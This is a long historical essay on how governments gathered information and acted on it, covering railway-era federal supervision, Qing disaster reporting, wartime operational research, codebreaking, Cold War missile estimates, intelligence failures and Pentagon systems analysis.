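Adams and Medina counties in Ohio gained no track between 1840 and 1860, and their market access rose by almost the same amount. Yet in the 1840s the journey to Washington became 20% shorter from Medina and only 4% shorter from Adams. In the 1850s it became 33% shorter from Medina and 48% shorter from Adams. If the federal government opened offices sooner in whichever county had recently become easier to reach, trade is an unlikely explanation.

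Mastrorocco and Teso ran the same test on eight other cities, including New York, Chicago and New Orleans, because a quick route to Washington might have brought prosperity in some way that market access does not measure. These cities were bigger commercial centres than Washington, but nobody supervised federal officials from them. With the other controls in place, travel time to these cities had no effect on federal presence.

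Controlling for track and market access cut the estimated effect roughly in half. Without those controls, much of the effect of ordinary economic growth would have been mistaken for an effect of supervision. The remaining effect is large. When travel time fell by one standard deviation (a little more than half), the probability of a federal presence rose by 10 percentage points.

Mastrorocco and Teso estimated that if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, the share of counties with a federal presence in 1900 would have been 14.5 percentage points lower, a difference of about 404 counties. The actual share stayed near 15% until 1859 and reached about 60% by 1905, so shorter journeys account for roughly a third of the increase. The Civil War, economic growth and new federal duties presumably explain much of the rest.

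### Fewer relatives and steadier jobs

Railways could have extended the government's reach without improving supervision, for example by making it easier for Washington to help local staff with hard problems, so Mastrorocco and Teso looked for signs that supervision mattered. Shorter journeys increased the number of managers and clerks, whose work was hard to judge from a distance, but not the number of labourers and other manual workers, whom the government often paid by the day or by the piece. Staff grew in the tax bureaus, where an official could quietly undervalue a cargo. They found no significant effect in the War, Navy and Interior departments.

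The result for clerks is less secure than the others. Travel time also predicts how many clerks a county had in the previous decade, before the journey became shorter. That earlier effect is much smaller, but it suggests that something besides supervision was bringing clerks to these counties.

Patronage declined too. Among counties with federal staff, turnover of managers and clerks was about 10 points lower in those one standard deviation closer to Washington in travel time. Employees there were also about half as likely to share a surname with someone in the same office, a rough sign of family hiring. After the Civil War, when Washington had reason to distrust Southerners, a one-standard-deviation fall in travel time raised the share of Southern-born employees by 14 points. Travel time had no such effect before the war, which fits the idea that supervision was replacing trust.

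None of these measures shows whether officials made better decisions. The staff lists record who worked where, but not whether a customs officer valued a cargo correctly. Low turnover may mean that a county kept its experienced staff, or that it could not remove bad ones. Mastrorocco and Teso found that counties with shorter travel times to Washington developed larger factories and became more urban. They suggest lower corruption as one possible reason, but leave the performance of local offices to later research. If better supervision helps a government collect more tax, whether the public benefits depends on how the government uses the money.

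### What the telegraph added

The published estimates are based only on railways, which carried inspectors and letters as well as goods. Mastrorocco and Teso's 2023 draft of the paper also examined the telegraph, using records of when American towns joined the network between 1844 and 1852. By 1852 the network had reached every major city, so there was little to compare in later years.

Joining the telegraph network did not make a county more likely to gain a federal presence. In counties that already had one, each additional connected town increased the number of clerks by about 8%. It also raised the probability of having a local manager by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the share of staff who left within two years by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 52%.

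These estimates deserve less confidence than the railway ones. The telegraph regressions controlled for population and manufacturing but not for railways or market access, and investors had good reason to connect busy towns first. A telegraph office also linked a town to New York and Baltimore, not just Washington, so the effect of supervision is hard to separate from that of business news.

A telegraph would plausibly help to run an existing office but not to open a new one. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect custom houses and report back. The Treasury could ask a collector by telegram what was in his warehouse, but someone had to go there to check. Mastrorocco and Teso calculate that a full round took 148 hours of uninterrupted travel in the median district and 440 hours in the two most remote districts. The railways of 1890 would have cut these times by about half.

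### Does cheap communication centralise?

An economic theory about firms suggests when a capital should take decisions itself. In a 2014 article, Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen distinguished technologies that make it easier to communicate from those that make it easier to find and analyse information. They predicted that the first kind would centralise decisions and the second would decentralise them.

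Suppose a customs officer meets an unusual case that would take him $5 worth of time to work out himself. Asking Washington by letter would cost $8, mostly in delay, so he decides alone. If a telegraph reduces the cost of asking to $3, he asks, and Washington decides. If a good reference manual then reduces the cost of working out the answer to $2, he goes back to deciding alone.

The American evidence conflicts with the first half of this theory. Mastrorocco and Teso found that, among counties with the same number of federal employees, those with shorter journeys to Washington were more likely to have a federal manager. On average, 32% of counties with federal staff had one, and a fall of one standard deviation in travel time raised the probability by about 12 percentage points. The estimates for the telegraph are in the same direction.

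Their explanation is that the simple form of the theory leaves out dishonesty. The officer in the example wants the right answer and lacks only knowledge, but a real collector might know the answer and prefer a bribe. A government that cannot check on such a person will give him as little authority as possible, and may give him more once it can check on him.

Both effects can operate at once, and their relative strength probably depends on what had constrained the capital. Ambassadors had discretion mainly because instructions were slow to arrive, whereas Washington worried that customs collectors would steal. Better communication lets a ministry instruct an ambassador, but it may also give a government enough confidence to put someone in charge of a distant custom house.

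However, the staff lists do not show how much authority moved. Mastrorocco and Teso identify managers by job title, such as chief clerk or head of a local office, but a county's new chief clerk might still have telegraphed Washington about every unusual case. Testing the theory properly would require records of individual decisions and who made them.

### Disaster reports in Qing China

Supervision by letter or telegraph depends on someone sending an honest report. Emperors of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, required local officials to report every natural disaster so that the court could organise relief. Senior provincial officials could send such reports directly to the emperor as secret memorials, in a locked box to which only the sender and the emperor had keys.

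In principle, any official who hid a flood risked exposure by a colleague. Miao, Noe and Yan (2024) checked whether this worked in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, comparing 8,035 memorials about disasters with local chronicles. When a chronicle recorded a disaster in a county in a given year, they found a report to the emperor less than half the time. In slides from 2025, Miao and colleagues put the share of concealed disasters at 54.7%. They also describe an emperor who found locusts inside the Forbidden City while his ministers insisted there was no locust plague.

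Officials left more disasters unreported when they had reason to protect one another, although some reports may be missing because an official had not heard of a small flood or thought it too minor to mention. The probability that officials failed to report a disaster rose by 2.5% with each additional year left before they were due for reassignment, since they would have to keep working with the colleagues they might expose. They also reported less when a superior had the emperor's trust and could more easily retaliate. Miao and colleagues link the missing reports to more famines and uprisings.

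China built its telegraph network mainly between 1881 and 1899. Thompson (2015), in *The Wire*, describes a system that combined express couriers with telegraph lines. Messages could reach Beijing much faster, but a governor who wanted to hide a drought could do so as easily by telegraph as by courier. Miao and colleagues accept that new information technology may not improve a central government's access to local knowledge.

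The telegraph could also have helped by giving the court sources that governors did not control. Officials had less to gain from not reporting a disaster if local newspapers or merchants could send out the news within hours. *Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025), from the Centre for Quantitative History, examines how the telegraph affected what the late Qing state learned about disasters and the relief it provided, but its abstract gives no estimate of either effect. According to the abstract, the state introduced the telegraph mostly for military purposes. This should make the telegraph's effects easier to isolate, because lines built for armies are less likely to have been placed in response to floods and famines.

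### Why the gains are clearer for traders

The same Chinese lines also affected markets. *Wiring China* (Hao, Li and Nye, 2022) used the different dates at which the telegraph reached each prefecture, a district below the province, to estimate its effect on rice prices in nine southern provinces. Its arrival in a pair of prefectures narrowed the gap between their prices by 6.6 percentage points, or 17.2% of the average gap. *Telegraph and capital market integration* (Hao and Wang, 2026) found that a telegraph connection also brought interest rates in two prefectures 1.27 percentage points closer together.

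India's experience was similar. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) studied rice and wheat prices in 192 districts of British India between 1862 and 1920, and found that telegraphs significantly reduced price differences even before railways arrived. This timing helps separate the effect of faster news from that of better transport. But telegraphs and railways together did not explain most of the convergence in Indian prices.

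A merchant who learns that rice is expensive in another prefecture can buy it cheaply at home, ship it and keep the profit. He has good reason to want an accurate price and to act on it quickly, and he soon finds out if his information was wrong. He may still depend on a distant agent who could cheat him, but traders had ways of dealing with that. The telegraph worked best for people who already had partners at the other end of the line. The Economic History Society's *Wiring China*, a summary of the Chinese rice study, reports that the telegraph had more effect in the home areas of long-distance merchant groups and in places where those groups had a clubhouse.

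A Qing governor who promptly reported a famine might be blamed for it, while the benefit went mostly to the people who received grain. The court might also take months to discover that a report was false. These differences are good reason to expect a smaller improvement in government than in trade.

Part of the contrast, though, arises because researchers can measure prices more easily than the quality of official decisions. They have monthly prices from hundreds of places, and a narrower gap between places is a reasonable sign that traders were using the news. They have no similar series for how well ministries made decisions, so the telegraph may have improved some of those decisions without the improvement showing up in the evidence.

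Even in markets, giving traders better information did not benefit everyone. When floods or drought struck a Chinese prefecture, the telegraph lowered grain prices there, presumably because merchants knew where to send supplies. *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices* found that the telegraph made extreme prices rarer and weakened the effect of local weather, but also made prices respond more to shocks in other connected regions. Because the extra grain had to come from other places, a family in a district with a good harvest could now pay more for rice when the crop failed elsewhere.

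## Codebreaking, operational research and satellite photographs, 1939 to 1983

Governments seldom learn of their mistakes as quickly as traders do, but the commanders who fought German submarines in the Second World War learned of theirs almost as quickly. Their advisers practised operational research, a new method in which scientists measured military operations under way and used the results to improve them. In the same war the Allies read enemy ciphers on a large scale, and by 1960 the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from space. But some governments with excellent intelligence still suffered surprise attacks.

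### The size of a convoy

The British physicist Patrick Blackett worked on anti-submarine problems for RAF Coastal Command and then, from the end of 1941, for the Admiralty. One problem was how many merchant ships should cross the Atlantic together. The Admiralty thought about 40 was best and forbade more than 60. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* explains that large convoys sailed more slowly and strained the ports, but let the navy give each one more escorts. The records seemed at first to favour small convoys. An attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so the extra escorts appeared to give no added protection.

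In fact this was an argument for large convoys. If an attack sinks the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy, each ship is safer in a bigger one. Blackett later published figures showing that convoys of fewer than 40 ships had averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while larger ones had averaged 54 and lost 1.1%. Small convoys therefore lost an average of 0.8 ships each, and large ones 0.6. To move 1,728 ships, the navy could run 54 small convoys and lose about 43 ships, or 32 large ones and lose about 19.

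The difference might have been due to chance, so Blackett's group looked for a reason. Escorts guard a convoy's perimeter, which grows more slowly than the number of ships inside it. The group calculated that the perimeter of an 80-ship convoy was about a seventh longer than that of a 40-ship one. Large convoys were also not much easier to find. An American wartime analysis on ibiblio estimated that a submarine could sight a single ship from 6 miles on average, an 8-ship convoy from 11 and a 64-ship convoy from 23, mostly by the smoke. If the chance of a sighting is proportional to that distance, the total risk of being sighted is 8 × 11 = 88 units for 64 ships in eight equal convoys, compared with 23 for the same ships in one convoy.

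Blackett wrote that he knew he believed the analysis favouring large convoys when he realised he would send his own children in one. The Admiralty raised the limit on convoy size in the spring of 1943. German submarines withdrew from the North Atlantic that May, so the change came too late to save many ships. The case for larger convoys therefore rests on the earlier records and on convoy geometry.

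Changes to depth-charge settings gave quicker feedback. Aircraft crews had been setting the charges to explode at about 100 feet, on the assumption that a submarine would dive when it saw the aircraft. E. J. Williams, a physicist at Coastal Command, read the crews' reports and noticed that they lost track of submarines that had gone deep. They could aim well only at submarines on or near the surface, where a charge exploding at 100 feet did little harm. Crews moved to shallower settings, eventually 25 feet, and sank a much larger share of the submarines they attacked. Better explosives contributed to the increase, but if Williams had been wrong, the next few months of attack reports would probably have shown it.

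According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, Blackett thought that analysts, rather than commanders, had found most of the vital problems.

Senior officers were harder to persuade when the findings conflicted with their plans. *Slide Rule Strategy* (Military History Now, 2023) reports Blackett's calculation that one B-24 Liberator bomber escorting convoys from Iceland would save at least half a dozen merchant ships in its working life of some 30 flights. If it bombed Berlin instead, it would drop less than 100 tons of bombs and kill perhaps two dozen people. The air staff was reluctant to give up bombers, and Blackett recalled that the difficulty was getting people to believe the figures.

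Calculations could also mislead. In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that bombing could make about a third of Germany's population homeless by the middle of 1943, and he expected this to break their spirit. Blackett thought the estimate of destruction was six times too high, and the government scientist Henry Tizard thought it was five times too high. The bombing went ahead. Cherwell's calculation looked much like Blackett's, but the cabinet could not learn from weekly reports whether German morale was breaking. Systems analysis, which succeeded operational research in the Pentagon, often had the same problem.

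### How much did Ultra change?

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, above all the German Enigma machine's ciphers, which codebreakers read at Bletchley Park in England. Britain kept it secret until the 1970s. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* describes how much new information followed the first disclosures. Historians had written the standard accounts of the war without this information, so they had good reason to revise them, and some may have overcorrected.

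Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, made one of the largest claims in a talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993). He estimated that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. He argued that without it the Allies would have lost more ships, taken longer to win in North Africa and delayed the Normandy landings. Each step is plausible, but the Allies would also have adapted, for instance by building more escorts. A four-year delay is especially hard to believe because the United States had atomic bombs by August 1945.

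Atlantic sinkings rose sharply between February and December 1942, when the codebreakers could not read the German submarines' cipher. This is an imperfect test of Ultra's value, because Ultra helped mainly by letting the Admiralty steer convoys away from danger, and many of the ships sunk were sailing alone off the American coast.

The following spring is also evidence against giving Ultra most of the credit. Groups of German submarines won several dramatic victories in February and March 1943, even though the codebreakers were reading the cipher again, with some gaps. Fisher reports in *Numbers are Essential* that the Allies then destroyed 40 submarines in May, after averaging 14 a month since January. Ultra had not improved nearly that much in two months. More escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar probably explain most of the change. The Germans were also reading the cipher that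 the Allies used for convoys, so each side was using the other's messages to direct its vessels.

A commander could believe Ultra and still lack the means to use it. Before the German airborne invasion of Crete in May 1941, Ultra gave General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence, an outline of the attack. His troops were short of radios, artillery and air cover, and he worried too much about a landing from the sea. The Germans took the island in less than two weeks.

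### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an insider's account, the press credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers.

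American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but not enough of it to settle the matter. The military writer Gresham recounts that President Dwight Eisenhower stopped the flights after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. A few months later, the first successful Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

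The intelligence agencies disagreed so widely in 1960 that they set out three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under the two larger ones, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of that year, the Soviets would at some point in 1961 be able to cripple most American bomber bases in a single salvo. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) contains the agencies' separate forecasts, and the later numbers come from estimates the State Department has published.

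| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles the United States bought in response, gave the highest numbers. Early in September 1961 opinions still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. Corona satellites then photographed most of the places where analysts suspected missile bases, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also reported that there were few. The estimate of 21 September, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward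 revision" based on "new information". Even an estimate of 10 launchers was probably too high, since the Soviets had about half a dozen launch pads for their only ICBM. The forecasts for 1963 were also too high. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for that year put the number in October at 105 to 120.

Kennedy accepted the new estimate but kept building missiles. In March 1961 he had asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to make Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. He did not reverse these plans in the autumn, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines carrying another 656 missiles.

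Politics explains some of this. Kennedy had promised to strengthen American forces, and Air Force commanders wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles. The photographs also showed how many launchers the Soviets had in 1961, but Kennedy was buying missiles for the middle of the decade and did not know how many the Soviets would have by then. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviets planned to build. Without the photographs Kennedy might have bought even more missiles, though nobody can say how many.

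The administration used the new numbers in its dispute with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, over Berlin. According to Weapons and Warfare, it faced a dilemma, because publishing them would discredit Khrushchev's boasts but might also push him to catch up. The press had the story by the end of September, and on 21 October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, spoke publicly of American superiority. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

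### Pearl Harbor: signals and noise

When Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the United States had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for more than a year. The standard explanation of why the attack still came as a surprise is in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". She found that different agencies held different signals and that secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed them.

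In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers read the message in October. Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in many ports, so the purpose was less obvious then than it is in hindsight. Other evidence pointed to an attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes, and earlier false alarms had made the Americans less watchful.

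False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 500, and alarming signs appear in 90% of the weeks before an attack but also in 10% of ordinary weeks. Over 500 weeks there will be about 50 false alarms and at most one real one. An officer who sees the signs should put the chance of attack at about 2%, which is nine times the usual level but still low.

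Whether an officer should act on a 2% probability depends on how burdensome the action is. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as this kind of choice, in which an analyst must either raise the alarm or wait to learn more. Keeping a fleet on full alert for years is a heavy burden, but moving aircraft apart and manning the guns for a week takes little effort.

Washington sent a warning of war on 27 November. The army commander in Hawaii took it as a warning about sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, sent another warning. The army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so his staff used commercial telegraph, and a messenger delivered the warning after the attack was over.

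The codebreaking historian David Kahn disputed part of Wohlstetter's account. He argued that better analysis could not have predicted the raid on Pearl Harbor, because no message the Americans had read before the attack mentioned it. He is probably right, but the Americans knew that war was close, and the commanders in Hawaii could have done more with that knowledge alone.

### Stalin in 1941

Joseph Stalin had more specific warnings than the Americans did. In the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, his spies in Berlin and Tokyo reported that an attack was coming, and Soviet intelligence tracked the German buildup on the border. On 17 June his security chief passed on a report from a source in the German air ministry that preparations were complete. Stalin wrote back with an obscene insult and called the source a disinformer. The historian Miles, in *The War Scare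 That Wasn't*, blames the failure in 1941 on the reaction to the intelligence, not on the intelligence itself.

Stalin's doubts had some basis. He did not expect Adolf Hitler to start a second war before the one with Britain was over, and German deception encouraged the idea that the troops were there to support demands for territory or grain. Several predicted dates had already passed without an attack. Churchill sent a warning in April based partly on Ultra, but Britain badly needed the Soviet Union as an ally, which gave it an obvious motive to create suspicion between Moscow and Berlin. The warning was genuine, as was the Zimmermann telegram, which Britain had given to Woodrow Wilson when it had a similar interest.

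Stalin had also made honesty dangerous by having several heads of military intelligence shot. On 20 March 1941 the current head, Filipp Golikov, sent him a report that described German invasion plans in some detail but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. Golikov may have believed this, but it was also the safest thing to tell Stalin, who was known to think the same.

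### Israel in 1973

Israeli intelligence officers failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria on 6 October 1973, even though they did not fear for their lives. Military intelligence, under General Eli Zeira, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the Concept".

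Zeira's central assumption about Egypt came from an excellent source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president. It described Egyptian policy accurately until October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his generals that they would fight with the weapons they had. Zeira had also been right to dismiss the alarm of May 1973, which cost the chief of staff some credibility. That success made Zeira more confident, although his central assumption was already out of date.

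In late September King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria was ready to attack. On 4 October Israeli aircraft photographed unusually large Egyptian forces along the Suez Canal, and Soviet advisers' families began to leave Egypt and Syria. The next day Zeira's department described the Egyptian preparations at length but still rated the chance of war as low. Israel called up its reserves only on the morning of the 6th, after Marwan warned that the attack would come that day. It began around 2 p.m., about four hours earlier than the Israelis expected.

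### Counting weapons and judging intentions

Measurement helped most when officials could measure the thing they were arguing about. The American argument of 1960 was about the number of launchers and Blackett's was about ships sunk, both of which could be counted. Soviet and Israeli intelligence had counted the forces on their borders fairly well, but they misjudged what the enemy's leader had decided to do, which a photograph could not show.

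The successes also depended on repetition. Coastal Command's crews attacked submarines hundreds of times, so someone could notice from the results when a rule was bad. Zeira had only one war to predict, and every quiet month before it seemed to confirm his view.

Finally, someone in charge had to accept the correction. The Admiralty eventually dropped its limit on convoy size, and Kennedy gave up a claim that had helped him win an election, but Stalin's subordinates learned not to correct him. Outcome bias makes a leader's willingness to accept correction hard to judge, because people call a leader who ignored a warning steady or stubborn depending on whether the warning turned out to be false or true.

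### RYAN: asking for alarming reports

In 1981 the Soviet Union set out to measure the warning signs of a nuclear attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for one, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018). The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB told its stations in the West to watch for signs such as rising stocks in blood banks and unusual activity by church leaders, and to report on some targets at least every two weeks.

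*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German records to describe how the programme grew. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park, and East German intelligence claimed to cover 226 of them. The KGB created 300 posts for the work. Fischer found no sign that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many should count as a warning. If each indicator had a 2% chance of looking suspicious for an innocent reason in a given fortnight, Moscow would see about six suspicious signs every fortnight in peacetime.

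A worse problem, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, was that stations had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". The reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more, in what he called a vicious circle. Here the superior had ordered the distortion, whereas subordinates often distort reports on their own initiative to please a superior or hide their failures. Stations may not always have sent alarming reports, however. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, recalled that RYAN amounted to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

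RYAN also lacked useful feedback, because when no attack came, a believer could always say that Soviet vigilance had prevented it. The KGB was still compiling monthly reports in April 1989.

How far the programme influenced Soviet leaders is disputed. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, concludes that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a surprise attack. It also describes a KGB computer model meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that striking first might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on this model, which used more than 40,000 weighted elements.

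Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet documents and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He describes RYAN as still a research project in late 1983. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that autumn that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made, and officials across the Soviet bloc distrusted the computers. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also thinks the usual account of RYAN's central role is probably wrong.

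Miles has the better evidence about the computer system. He has less evidence that the stations' ordinary reports had no effect, since those could alarm Moscow without a computer. But Andropov's fears came before RYAN, so the programme was probably more a result of them than their cause. Even Andropov told the East Germans in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one, and he added that he might be wrong.

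### How dangerous was November 1983?

The argument about RYAN matters mainly because of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the release of nuclear weapons. Miles (2021) recounts in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that in the exercise's script, proxy wars in the Middle East led to a Soviet attack on Europe. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American panel thought that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year.

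Miles points out that the Soviet bloc had watched similar exercises for years and knew much of this one's script in advance. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear stage, which they would probably not have done if they had expected a real attack. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, spent its next meeting on domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member, said the exercise had never come up.

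On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite indicated that American missiles were on the way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his view at once. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that this incident may reveal more about the danger of nuclear war than Able Archer does. People who expected an attack would have found it harder to dismiss the warning.

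Much of the evidence that Soviet leaders were calm comes from the memories of officials who had reason to appear calm, and many Soviet files remain closed. The National Security Archive (2025) has republished American documents that the State Department removed from its official history, including intelligence that the alert of one Soviet air army involved "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". That is serious even if the Politburo knew nothing about it, because forces at high readiness can misread each other. The Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, so the remaining dispute is mostly about the risk of a mistake lower down the chain of command.

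Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. The panel thought he was right but had acted on instinct, because Washington had given commanders no guidance. If he had known more about the Soviet preparations, he might have recommended an American alert, which the Soviets would have seen.

The panel also criticised the American estimates of 1984, which treated the Soviet fears as propaganda. It wanted analysts to state how likely each explanation was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the fears were propaganda. If needlessly toning down an exercise would do 1 unit of harm and ignoring real fears would do 100, the government should still tone it down, because the expected harm is 0.8 units from doing so and 20 from ignoring the fears.

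On 18 November 1983, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them it had no such intention. His national security adviser later remembered him as more dismissive, but Torigian, drawing on Miles's work, thinks Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare was one reason he sought steadier relations with Moscow. If Miles is right that there was no war scare over Able Archer, an exaggerated report helped Reagan towards a better policy.

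## Systems analysis in the Pentagon and its spread, 1961 to 1971

Systems analysis compares policy options by their modelled cost and effect. It grew out of wartime operational research, but it dealt with unbuilt weapons and hypothetical wars, so analysts could seldom learn from results. Researchers developed it at RAND, which the US Army Air Forces (later the US Air Force) had set up soon after the Second World War to study future weapons.

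The choice of measure caused trouble from the start. In 1950 a RAND team ranked bomber designs by the damage they could do for a given sum and recommended large numbers of cheap turboprop aircraft. Soviet defences would have shot many of them down, and the team had put no value on the crews' lives. The Air Force rejected the advice.

In 1951 the Air Force asked Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta Wohlstetter's husband, to study where to put its overseas bomber bases. His team compared what each option would cost if the Soviets struck first, and found that bombers at overseas bases would probably be destroyed on the ground. It was cheaper to keep them in the United States and use foreign airfields only for refuelling. The Air Force largely accepted these findings.

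Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, became defence secretary in January 1961 and brought several RAND economists into the Pentagon. They included Alain Enthoven, then 30, who later ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. Enthoven and Rowen (1961) explained their approach to defence planning to economists in *Defense Planning and Organization*.

### Budgeting by mission

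Before 1961 the defence secretary usually gave each service a share of the budget and let it decide most of the details. The budget covered one year and listed spending by type, such as pay, equipment and construction. The Navy's Polaris missiles and the Air Force's Minuteman missiles had much the same job but appeared in different budgets, so nobody had to compare them. The Army planned to send troops overseas quickly, while the Air Force, which would have to carry them, preferred to spend its money on bombers.

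McNamara's planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS) had three stages. Planners worked out what the forces had to be able to do. Programmers grouped forces from all the services by mission, such as nuclear retaliation or moving troops, and projected their costs over five years. Budget staff then turned the first year of the programme into a request to Congress. In 1961, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* already covered five years, recommending nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967 and giving their costs.

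A one-year budget can make a new weapon look cheap. The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended the Poseidon, a submarine missile with several warheads. It would cost $700 million in the first year and $3.2 billion over five, so a one-year budget would have shown less than a quarter of that total.

The same memorandum has a good example of the method. It gives the ten-year cost, in millions of dollars, of each thousand pounds of missile payload:

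| Payload counted | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| All payload owned | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| On alert and reliable | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Also surviving a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Also surviving a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

By the simplest measure, Minuteman costs less than a third as much as Polaris. After a heavy attack it costs almost twice as much, because only a tenth of the reliable missiles in the silos survive (6.2 ÷ 62.0), while the submarines at sea are hard to find. Polaris becomes the better buy when fewer than about 20% of the reliable Minuteman missiles would survive (6.2 ÷ 31.8). The choice depends on how heavy an attack the United States should expect, so a secretary of defense can see from the table which assumption he needs to argue about.

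### How many warheads are enough?

Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith gave the best-known example in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). McNamara wanted the United States to have "assured destruction", the ability to destroy Soviet society even after a Soviet surprise attack. The analysts estimated the damage that different numbers of warheads would do if they reached their targets. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

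| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Added deaths per 100 extra warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

The returns fall because the first warheads destroy the largest cities, leaving smaller places for later ones. Doubling the number of delivered warheads from 400 to 800 would destroy only one more percentage point of Soviet industry. If 400 did not deter the Soviet leaders, 800 probably would not either, so McNamara could refuse requests for more missiles without claiming that they would do nothing.

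The table cannot show how much destruction is enough. McNamara's standard was destroying 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry, which Enthoven and Smith called a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their book. About 200 delivered warheads would have met that standard. Killing 44% of the population would have required six times as many.

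A government also has to buy more warheads than it expects to deliver. If half of its missiles would survive an attack and 80% of the survivors would work, it needs 1,000 warheads to deliver 400. If only a quarter would survive, it needs 2,000. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* of September 1967, McNamara said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case", which raised the number further. His staff wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. The total of 1,200 megatons was far out on the flat part of the curve. This insurance against the failure of one or two of the three forces affected the size of the arsenal more than the curve did.

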